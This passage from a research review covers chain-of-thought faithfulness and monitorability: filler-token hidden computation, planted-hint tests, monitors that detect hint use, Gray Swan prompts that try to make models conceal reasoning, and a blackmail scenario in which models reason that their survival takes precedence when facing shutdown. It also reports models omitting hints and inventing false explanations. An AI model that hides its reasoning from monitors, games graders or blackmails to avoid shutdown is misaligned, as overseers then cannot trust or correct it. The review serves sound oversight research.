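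More recent models benefit without any such training. Greenblatt found that counting to 300 raised Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51% on competition mathematics. Rows of dots and nonsense Latin worked about as well, and so did repeating the question five times. The first model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found larger gains in two Chinese models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Other models gained nothing or got worse:

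| Model | Task | No filler | Filler | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Random arithmetic | 46.8% | 58.7% | Greenblatt |
| GPT-4 | Random arithmetic | 10.5% | 10.3% | Greenblatt |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Random arithmetic | 53.2% | 31.8% | Greenblatt |
| DeepSeek V3 | Systems of equations | 31.1% | 61.0% | Brauer and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | Systems of equations | 18.4% | 36.4% | Brauer and colleagues |
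| Llama 4 Maverick | Four-digit multiplication | 77.0% | 82.7% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Qwen3-235B | Four-digit multiplication | 69.6% | 69.2% | Baherwani and colleagues |

Gemini 3 Pro's drop is odd, because repeating the question raised its score on the same arithmetic to 68.3%.

Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 to add two numbers it had to recall, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, with ten dots before the answer. They could read the first number from the model's activations at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, the activations usually contained both numbers but not the sum.

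To test whether the model used these values, they took pairs of questions such as "the age at which Mozart died plus 93" that added the same number to different recalled facts. They copied the stored activations at the filler positions from the first question into the second. In 13% of cases the model then gave the first question's answer. In the other cases, that answer typically rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of likely tokens. So at least part of the calculation ran through the filler positions, where the text contains no information about it.

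Filler can also help without hidden calculation. Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from attending to anything before them, including the question. With no worked examples in the prompt, the model's multiplication score still improved. Those positions could not have been working on the problem, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing where the model attended. Some fillers also change how a model responds. Lists of fruits or animals made Qwen3.5-397B abandon the short answer format, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. Researchers therefore need a test like the transplants before they can attribute a gain from filler to hidden calculation.

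The gains are also small next to those from real reasoning. Greenblatt estimates that repeating the question lengthens a capable model's horizon by a factor of about 1.3. Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate values appeared across the dots in the same order, from lower layers to higher, as in an immediate answer. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler seems to spread a single pass over more positions, whereas writing out a result lets the model start again from the first layer with that result. Still, when a model does better with a long chain of thought than without one, part of the improvement may come from the chain's length rather than its content.

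### Chaining remembered facts

Models have been much worse at reasoning silently when they have to recall one fact to know which fact to recall next. Researchers call questions that require two such steps two-hop questions. For example, to name the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died, a model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon.

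Tests can overestimate this ability when a model can reach the answer by a shortcut. *How Well Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name near "United States" so often that it can answer without working out the year. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ruled out such shortcuts by training models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without writing out their reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

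In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt built questions by chaining together unrelated real facts. To limit the benefit of guessing, he kept the most common answer to each type of question below 5% of answers. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions with filler, and 46% and 18% without it. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7% with filler, and GPT-4 got 9.7% and 3.9% at its best. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

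Opus 4.5 seems to have trouble when it must combine remembered facts to work out which fact to recall next. It could add two remembered numbers 86% of the time, since it can look both up in parallel, but its score fell to 7% when the question asked for the element whose atomic number was the sum. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated them, Opus 4.5 followed three hops perfectly and four hops more than 75% of the time, so chaining alone doesn't explain the difficulty.

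Earlier work that Brauer and colleagues cite suggests an explanation. Networks tend to find the first fact in early layers and the second in later ones. If a network finds the first fact too late, the layers that could have used it have already run. Researchers who copied the late result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. Writing the fact down has a similar effect.

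These recall results predate Astra, which followed chains of up to ten look-ups without an error in the September tests. Astra's low scores on KenKen and crosswords suggest that puzzles with many interlocking constraints are now a better test of the limits of silent reasoning.

### What raises the ability

Pachocki and colleagues found that better base models reason better without writing, so general progress in pretraining is one cause of Astra's longer horizon. Recurrent depth is another. OpenAI says Astra is no more than twice as deep as GPT-4 even with recurrence, yet its horizon in the UK institute's test was more than eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's. The two figures are compatible because the horizon is measured in human minutes, which need not rise in proportion to depth, but we can't tell from them how much each cause contributed.

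*Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), a commentary on the release, estimates that general progress alone would have given Astra a horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, and argues that something else must explain the rest. It also quotes Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, who attributes the fall in Astra's monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than to architecture. OpenAI is better placed to know, but it has an interest in the answer. A leak of the test problems would also explain some of the excess over that estimate.

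Training models directly to benefit from filler has so far had little success. Baherwani and colleagues tried it with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-235B. The model came to strongly favour certain filler, such as lists of colours and fruits, but gained no lasting advantage from it. Training on examples also failed. The team still expects developers to keep trying, because shorter outputs are cheaper to serve.

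## Planted hints: does the text reveal what changed the answer?

A model can copy a suggested answer from the prompt without writing out any reasoning, so it does not need to mention the suggestion in its chain of thought. To test whether models mention it anyway, researchers ask the same question with and without a planted suggestion. When the answer changes, they know the suggestion was one cause, and they can check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

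### The design

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they biased the prompts for a set of reasoning tasks, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority or by making the answers in the worked examples follow a positional pattern. The models' answers moved towards the planted ones, but their written reasoning did not mention why. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* treats this as evidence against a simple picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer, because something in the prompt was affecting the answer by another route.

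Most later versions use multiple-choice questions. Researchers ask a question and record the model's answer, say A. They ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as a sentence reporting that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its chain of thought credits the hint, usually by having another language model judge the text. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) gives the formula for the resulting score, which in words is

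mention rate = (answers that moved to the hint, with text crediting it) / (answers that moved to the hint)

The formula leaves out answers that don't change when the hint is added, although these are usually the majority. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, Meek and colleagues found that models kept their correct answer in 67–76% of cases despite a misleading hint, and that many models often failed to mention the hint in those cases too. This omission matters less because the hint didn't change the answer, but it shows that models also leave out things they may have considered and rejected.

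### Answers that would have changed anyway

Models sometimes change their answer for reasons other than the planted hint. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that randomness and small wording differences changed 1–5% of answers, while hints changed 10–30% of reasoning models' answers. If an accidental change matches the hinted option, the formula wrongly counts the text as omitting the hint's influence, even though the hint didn't cause the change.

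Chen and colleagues corrected for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), the model for most later studies. They assumed that accidental changes fall evenly on the available options. Suppose that, on questions with four options, 30 answers move to the hinted option and 10 move to the other two between them. That is about five accidental changes for each of those two, so the hinted option probably received about five as well, and the hint caused about 25 of the 30 changes. If 10 of the 30 texts mention the hint, the raw rate is 10 out of 30, or 33%, and the corrected rate is 10 out of 25, or 40%.

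METR pointed out that when the hint is correct, chance changes of answer are not spread evenly across the options. It ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice, without hints, on 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark. The model got 52 wrong the first time, and 16 of those right the second time. If the second prompt had contained a correct hint, all 16 changes would have looked like hidden use of it. A model that can rule out one or two options will also guess the right one more often than the correction assumes. Hints that point to a wrong answer largely avoid this problem, because a model that tries again is not especially likely to pick that particular wrong option.

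### How often models mention the hint

Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in questions from GPQA and from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off. Models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

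Young repeated the experiment in March 2026 on twelve reasoning models with public weights. He used 498 MMLU and GPQA questions and the same six kinds of hint, always pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted option, and it credited the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation. For example, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but they credited the hint in 56.3% and 81.0% of cases, respectively.

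The kind of hint mattered about as much as the model:

| What the prompt said about the hinted option | Texts crediting the hint |
|---|---|
| The model itself chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is correct | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists it as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained it from the answer key without authorisation | 79.4% |

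Models were least likely to mention social pressure and most likely to mention hints that involved breaking rules, although Young had predicted that they would mention subtle hints least. That order may not hold for other wordings. Anthropic had earlier found almost the reverse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which mentioned an expert's opinion 60% of the time and a leaked grading function 0% of the time. Young's hint described the grader in plain English, whereas Anthropic's used a snippet of code. METR changed how it presented two of Anthropic's hints and found that the rates were sensitive to the details.

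Wording may also help explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the original. Young adds that the model may have changed since and that his judge used a broader definition of a mention. A second scoring method applied to his data gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%, so the choice of judge alone can move the result by more than ten points. We can therefore learn little about a model from a single mention rate. Comparisons between models tested with the same hints and the same judge are more reliable. All twelve of Young's models left out a decisive hint in at least a tenth of cases.

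Someone who sees only the final answer is far less likely to learn about the hint. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers shown to the user. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, the figures were 93.0% and zero. A keyword search is cruder than a judge, since a text can contain the word "professor" without crediting the professor's opinion, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

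### Correct hints and wrong ones

Young's hints were all wrong, which probably made his rates higher than correct hints would have. Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1’s Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases and a helpful one in fewer than 2%. It rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had a helpful hint, so these hints were affecting its reasoning even though the text hardly ever mentioned them.

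A rerun of Chen and colleagues' test in August 2026 found the same pattern in all thirty models it covered, including recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Every model still followed some wrong hints, and every model was more likely to credit a hint when it was wrong than when it was correct, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of that gap arose because, as METR had pointed out, a model that gets a question right on its second attempt may not have used the hint. When the researchers dropped every question that a model could get right in five further tries without a hint, the median gap fell to 19 points. An automated system ran the experiments, which people had designed. It could read only summaries of the newest models' reasoning, so comparisons between old and new models are unreliable, but the gap between correct and wrong hints does not depend on those comparisons.

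This is probably because a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own working, so the model has to deal with the conflict in the text. A correct hint fits whatever argument the model finds, so the model can give that argument without mentioning the hint. If so, the test is most likely to reveal a hint's influence when it leads to a visible mistake.

### Hints that arrive through tools

In most of these experiments, the hint appears beside the question. An AI agent, which acts for a user by calling software tools, also reads emails, search results and stored notes, any of which might sway it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) introduces FACE-Eval, which tests whether the source of an influence matters. The test asks 15 models with public weights questions that have no agreed answer. In one scenario,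 a county board must vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the prompt also contains evidence of the user's political views.

The evidence was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer those views. It appeared in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, in the same words both times. The researchers counted only cases where the model took no firm side without the evidence.

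A passing mention of the user's views was not enough. The chain of thought had to state an intention to tailor the answer to them. If F is the share of all answers that follow the user's views and V is the share of those whose text states this intention, then

unstated adoption = F × (1 − V)

If half the answers follow the user's views and 60% of those come with a stated intention to do so, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the user's views without a stated intention.

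Every model stated the intention less often when the evidence came through a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when it had to infer the user's views than when it was told them. The difference in V between tool and user evidence ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. OLMo seldom followed evidence from tools, so its low V there led to little unstated adoption. Across the 15 models, unstated adoption was 3 to 21 points higher for evidence from tools than for evidence from the user.

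Eleven of the models took a separate test in which they had to identify the user's leanings from the evidence alone. All were right more than 80% of the time, so failure to understand the evidence does not explain these results. Gema and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have taught models to treat tool results differently, or that models report information from the two sources differently. The researchers wrote the tool calls themselves, so they have not shown what happens when an agent chooses to look something up.

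Instructions did not reliably narrow the gap between how often models acknowledged evidence from tools and how often they acknowledged evidence from user messages. Telling models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because the models acknowledged evidence from the user less often. Telling models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

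Gema and colleagues also had a separate model, GPT-5.6-Luna, judge from each transcript whether the answer had been tailored to the user. Its AUROC was 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Showing it the chain of thought as well as the answer raised the AUROC by 0.010 to 0.019 when the evidence was in user messages and made no detectable difference when the evidence came from tools. In this setting, therefore, the chain of thought gave a capable monitor almost no information that it could not have inferred from the answer.

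### Hints that take work to use

All the hints so far are easy to use. A professor's opinion needs no decoding, and even inferring someone's politics from their emails may take little serial reasoning. In August 2025, METR published a study of hints that are hard to use. If the argument from necessity is right, a model must write something down to use such a hint, but not necessarily something a reader can understand.

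METR built on Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4. After reproducing the Claude 3.7 result, it replaced the multiple-choice questions with 199 hard mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, so guessing was very unlikely to succeed. For each model, it kept only the problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. If the model then solved one with a hint, it had almost certainly used the hint.

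METR wrote 131 hints, 41 of them by hand. The other 90 paired each of 15 formats, such as an email or a record of a code change, with each of six levels of reasoning. One hint was a record of a code change that gave the expected answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. Another was an email containing a riddle about a donkey eating pasta, with a reply explaining that the target was four more than the riddle's answer.

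To grade the hints, METR showed each model a hint without the mathematics problem and made it give the number immediately, repeating this with 100 variations of each hint. METR called a hint trivial if the model was right at least 99% of the time, and classed it as requiring a chain of thought if the model was right at most 1% of the time. The three hints taken from Anthropic's tests were trivial for every model, so those tests had covered only cases where the model could use the hint without writing about it.

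Another language model, OpenAI's o3, then applied METR's strict and relaxed standards of faithfulness. Here the strict one required the text to acknowledge the hint, while the relaxed one also accepted a text that showed every major step in working it out. METR illustrates the difference with a hint that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2":

| What the chain of thought contains | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
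| It attributes the answer 23 to an image, which is where the hint appeared | Faithful | Faithful |
| It claims that a dream said to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 to get 23 | Unfaithful | Faithful |
| It claims that divine inspiration supplied the number 23 | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |

Under the strict standard, models were unreliable even on complex hints. Under the relaxed standard, more than 97% of texts were faithful when the model had a 70% or lower chance of decoding the hint immediately. METR then manually reviewed the texts that o3 had marked as unfaithful. Among 21,272 runs with hints that required a chain of thought, it found three in which the model plausibly hid both the steps and the hint. Even these three may be errors, because the models may have solved the mathematics themselves on the eleventh attempt.

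When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B needed written steps, people could follow the steps they wrote. But the text often didn't show where those steps came from. Someone who read about the dream would see how the model got 23 but be wrong about why it was multiplying 8 by 2.

### Detecting a hint without an admission

METR also tested whether a reader could tell that a model had used a hint even when its chain of thought did not acknowledge it. METR gave o3 the mathematics problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the hint, and asked whether the model had really solved the problem. On prompts not used to design this detector, o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a hint and correctly identified 96.2% of those that did not. It still caught about 99% of the runs that used trivial hints, where the chain of thought was often unfaithful.

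A team from the security company Gray Swan spent 119 hours looking for prompts that would make models hide what they were doing. One prompt told the model to shout "Eureka!" and state the answer. Another had it talk like a caveman who feels numbers in trees and stars. Some prompts made the reasoning much less faithful when the hints were easy, but not when they were hard. None defeated the detector, because the texts were so strange that they plainly contained no honest solution.

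These figures are much better than the monitor's in FACE-Eval, probably because the tasks differ. A competition problem requires a derivation, so a correct number without one stands out. An opinion about a county board's vote can rest on ordinary arguments for either side, so the text can look complete even if the model chose its side to please the user. METR itself warns that a chain of thought may give no sign of simple influences, such as an applicant's ethnicity affecting how a model rates a CV.

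The way METR obtained its runs may also have made detection easier. Models often ignored the hints (Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time), so METR used a prompt that strongly pushed models to use them. This may have made the texts mention hints more often or look odder than usual. The two groups of runs also came from different problems. Runs with hints used problems the model had never solved, and runs without hints used ones it had solved at least once in ten tries, so the detector may have picked up differences in difficulty. A monitor's success can also mislead. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, by Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), a monitor correctly separated answers that an expert's supposed opinion had changed from answers it had not, but so did a simple rule that looked only at the final answer.

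A specificity of 96.2% means 38 false alarms for every 1,000 runs in which the model doesn't use an illicit hint. If a model used illicit hints in one run out of 1,000, a monitor checking 100,000 runs would detect about 99 of the 100 cases and raise nearly 3,800 false alarms. METR acknowledges that its error rates may be too high for some uses.

METR tried to elicit concealment only by prompting, so its results may not show what a model trained to conceal could do. The results may also become outdated, because hints that require written reasoning can become trivial as models improve. GPT-6 Astra can do far more without written reasoning than the models of 2025, so it could probably use some of those hints without showing its steps.

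### What a missing mention proves

Most of these studies call a text unfaithful if it leaves out a hint that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that such a text may only be incomplete, since it can omit the hint without giving a false account of the rest. Like Barez and colleagues, they start from the network's distributed computation, but they see omissions as compression, which is necessary when describing that computation in sentences. They accept that the hint test measures whether a model reports a known influence, but they don't accept it as a measure of faithfulness.

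Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result. Three small models from the Llama and Gemma families did not mention at least 80% of the hints that had changed their answers, whether the hint was a professor's opinion, a line of metadata or black squares marking an option. They then applied other tests to the texts that did not mention the hint.

In one test, the researchers replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had been contributing to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one small model. In another test, they trained the model to unlearn a single written step and checked whether its immediate answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the texts they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

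They also tested whether more samples would bring the hint to light. They generated 128 responses to each question and kept the n responses that moved to the hinted answer, of which c mentioned the hint. The chance that a random selection of k responses includes at least one mention is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over questions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. For the professor's opinion, Gemma's score rose to nearly 0.9 with 16 responses, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the model had the hint available and merely left it out of most accounts.

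Finally, they measured how much of the hint's effect passed through the text. Let p(question, text) be the probability of the hinted answer given a question and a chain of thought. Then, averaged over questions,

direct effect = p(hinted question, original text) − p(original question, original text)

indirect effect = p(original question, hinted text) − p(original question, original text)

"Hinted text" is the chain of thought that the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 10%. If adding the hint but keeping the original text raises it to 30%, the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If keeping the original question but swapping in the hinted text raises it to 40%, the indirect effect is 30 points. The professor's opinion had a clear indirect effect in all three small models on all three sets of questions, although the texts never mentioned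 the professor. Metadata acted mainly directly, while black squares acted mainly through the text. In Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the text written after a metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

These results show that a text can affect the answer even when it doesn't mention the hint, but not that it describes the decision accurately. Replacing the text, unlearning a step and measuring the indirect effect all test whether the answer depends on the text. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to write a one-sided case for B without mentioning the professor, and that case might then lead it to answer B. The text would pass these tests, but a reader would believe that the model chose B on its merits. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* makes the same point formally. It requires a faithful text to be sufficient for the answer, necessary for it and complete,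 and notes that a text can be necessary while omitting something in the prompt that affected the answer.

The sampling test is weaker than it looks. If a model mentions a hint in only 13% of its responses to each question, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A model that occasionally mentions the hint would therefore produce much the same curve as Gemma's. Zaman and Srivastava reply that occasional mentions should produce rising curves for every kind of hint, whereas the small models' curves for metadata and black squares stayed nearly flat. But they had also proposed that a flat curve indicates genuine unfaithfulness, so by their own criterion the defence fails for two of the three hints in those models. Their automatic judge adds to the doubt, since only 36% of the mentions it reported were real and it missed 69% of the real ones. They got the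 same results when they repeated the first two tests on texts that contained none of the hint's wording, but they did not repeat the sampling test this way, and in that test every extra response is another chance for a false mention.

The strongest objection to the incompleteness view is that compression should remove minor details first, yet these texts leave out the hint, which by design changed the answer. Mentioning the hint would also take only a few words. Lack of space is a poor explanation, because Chen and colleagues found that texts omitting the hint were longer on average than those mentioning it, although Young found no consistent relation between length and mention rate across his twelve models. In FACE-Eval, setting GPT-OSS to reason for longer did reduce unstated adoption, as Zaman and Srivastava would predict. But a higher setting made no detectable difference for DeepSeek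 V4 Pro, and it helped in only one of four conditions for Inkling, another large model.

One way to avoid the limits of the chain of thought is to ask the model afterwards what changed its answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a sentence into the reasoning of three models that were listing, for example, the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. The sentence was an instruction to leave out Einstein, with either a mild reason (propagandists had misused his name) or an extreme one (hatred of humans). The models included the expected name more than 99% of the time without the inserted sentence, but in only 7% to 44% of responses with it, depending on the model and the reason.

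The researchers then asked the models why the name was missing. When the inserted reason was extreme, Qwen3-8B gave the true cause 1.0% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 5.1% and Qwen3-235B 17.9%. More often the models made up a respectable explanation, such as including a variety of fields, which made their accounts false and not just incomplete. When the inserted reason was mild, Qwen3-235B gave the true cause 70.9% of the time, so it was able to report the cause but did so much less often when the cause was embarrassing.

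This experiment shows that models can replace a decisive influence with an invented one, even when they are asked about it directly and have plenty of room to answer. So when a chain of thought doesn't mention a hint, a reader cannot assume that the reasons it gives are true but incomplete. The experiment does not settle what a missing mention means, however, because the inserted sentence was in the chain of thought, where any reader could see it, and the false accounts came only in the later explanations. The models also had to account for words that someone else had put there.

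## Editing the text: does the answer depend on it?

Hao and colleagues' models left Einstein off their lists because of a sentence that someone else had inserted, so text in a chain of thought can affect an answer. To test whether a model's own steps also affect its answer, researchers truncate, corrupt or replace them. If the answer depends on the steps, it should change.

An example from *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) shows why an unchanged answer is harder to interpret. A model writes that a woman with 5 apples buys 3 more, which makes 8. The experimenter changes the 3 to 7 and the 8 to 12. The model might carry the error forward and answer 12. It might notice that the number in the problem is 3 and correct the total to 8. Or it might continue with 8 as though the altered step were not there. The answer is 8 in both of the last two cases, although the model has plainly used the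 text when it corrects the error and may have ignored it when it simply continues.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

Most of these tests go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Lanham and colleagues studied a 175-billion-parameter assistant model that wrote roughly four sentences of reasoning before answering each question from eight multiple-choice benchmarks.

The researchers began with forced answering. They cut off the reasoning after each sentence in turn, made the model choose an answer from what was left, and plotted how often that answer matched the one it gave after the full text. The area above that curve is 0 if the answer is the same wherever the cut falls, and it is larger when the model settles on its answer later. A low value means that the model could give its final answer before it wrote most of the reasoning.

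Next they had another language model write a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, discarded everything after it and let the original model continue. In one question, 30% of an imaginary people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. When the 24% in the reasoning was changed to 20%, the model worked out 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

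| Test | Area when the text is cut | Area when a mistake is added | Points of accuracy gained from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

Reasoning changed the model's answer to more than 60% of the algebra problems, but to fewer than 10% of the questions in three school science tests. How much the answers depended on the reasoning did not predict how much it improved them. The logic answers depended on it more than any others except the algebra answers, yet it hardly improved them. On HellaSwag, reasoning made the answers worse.

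The paraphrase test checked whether the choice of words carried hidden information. A model reworded the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question, and the original model continued from there. Its accuracy barely changed, so the exact wording probably carried no important information. The fourth test was the filler experiment described earlier, in which strings of dots did not help.

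Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. Models below 13 billion parameters gained little from reasoning on these tests, so they may have been too weak to use it. On addition problems, the answers with and without reasoning agreed more often when the model was larger or the sum was shorter.

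*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports the opposite trend on a different task. Models track four boxes through a series of swaps and write down the full order after each swap. The experimenters corrupt one of these orders and count how often the rest of the text and the answer follow it. Larger models followed the corrupted order more often, whatever further training they had received.

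The two results are compatible. Without written steps, every capable model scored about 4% on the boxes task, which is chance, so none had another way to get the answer. But a large model could answer many of the 2023 questions without them. An answer therefore seems to depend more on the text when that model can't do the task without writing, as the argument from necessity predicts.

### Models that repair the damage

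Reasoning models often check their own work, so an answer that stays the same after an edit is harder to interpret. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited correct chains from nine reasoning models with public weights. The problems included 600 from mathematics competitions that every model could solve. They edited each chain at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and had the model continue eight times from each edit. Some edits added a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact, and others filled a step with random characters or replaced it with a paragraph from Wikipedia.

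In most conditions, the models still solved nearly every problem in at least five of the eight continuations. Larger models recovered more often, and early edits did more harm than late ones. The models recovered partly by doing more written work. Noise and errors could more than triple the length of the chain, and phrases of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check" helped the models recover. Someone who checked only the final answers would miss this and conclude that the text hardly mattered.

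Paraphrasing lowered accuracy here, unlike in 2023. The paraphrased chains contained fewer expressions of doubt and ended sooner, so the models probably did less checking. That could explain the drop even if no information was hidden in the wording.

In *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, Saffarini tried to separate reading corrupted reasoning from repairing it by asking models for two answers, one that follows the text and one worked out from scratch. The study tested eleven OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with four kinds of error in each of 30 problems, and scored 56.1% of the 1,320 trials as faithful. The newest models scored 67–69% and the smallest 35–42%. Because the prompt asked for an answer that follows the text, these scores may partly measure how well a model can follow an argument on request, rather than whether its own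 answers normally depend on its reasoning.

When asked whether a corrupted chain contained an error, Saffarini's models detected it only 4.1% of the time with a hint and 1.5% without. By contrast, in a test by von Recum and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 located the first error in arithmetic chains with 91% accuracy. The format of the question may explain much of the difference. When Saffarini used a template with numbered steps, apparent detection rose above 95%, because models could succeed by matching strings.

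### Letting the model write the alternative

Another weakness of an experimenter's edit is that the model might never have written the new sentence itself. Resampling avoids this by having the model write the replacement.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each. For a sentence Sᵢ, they generated 100 continuations of the text up to and including Sᵢ. They generated another 100 from just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence Tᵢ in its place. Models often write much the same sentence again, so the researchers kept only the continuations in which Tᵢ differed in meaning. The importance of the sentence is then

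importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(answer | a different Tᵢ) ‖ p(answer | Sᵢ) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D_KL[p ‖ q] = Σ p(a) ln( p(a) / q(a) ), summed over the possible answers a

Suppose 80 of the 100 continuations that keep the sentence end in answer A and 20 in answer B. Of the continuations that replace it, 50 start with a sentence that is different enough from the original, and 20 of these end in A and 30 in B. The probabilities of A and B are then 0.8 and 0.2 with the sentence, and 0.4 and 0.6 without it. The sentence's importance is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38. It would be zero if the probabilities were the same with and without the sentence.

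Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or went back to an earlier point were the most important, ahead of those that recalled facts or did calculations. Under forced answering, however, calculations ranked highest on the same chains. A calculation changes what the model would answer if stopped there, but once the plan is in place, the model will usually do the calculation anyway.

One problem asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four bits to get 20, but the right answer is 19 because the leading zero does not count. In sentence 13 the model started converting the number to decimal, which eventually led it to 19. Resampling showed that expected accuracy jumped at this sentence. Forced answering did not show the jump, because a model stopped there had not yet worked out the answer.

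The main results come from only 20 chains from one model, and the method takes a lot of compute. These chains averaged 144 sentences, so analysing one took roughly 14,400 continuations.

A model may also bring back an idea later in the text after an experimenter has removed it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore regenerated the text until the idea did not return, and measured its effect, or importance, only in those continuations. They used a scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In chains that led to blackmail, the four models sometimes wrote sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Such sentences disappeared after one to four regenerations, and their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a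 larger effect.

The choice to blackmail hardly depended on the sentence about survival, though a reader would naturally take that sentence as the motive. Macar and colleagues caution that they tested only the text. The activations could still contain a tendency towards self-preservation that deleting a sentence would not remove.

They also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, for example by raising doubts. Sentences written by hand or taken from other chains had effects close to zero. Sentences that the model generated at that point, with the same intended meaning, had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. Studies that rely on handwritten edits may therefore underestimate how much answers depend on the text.

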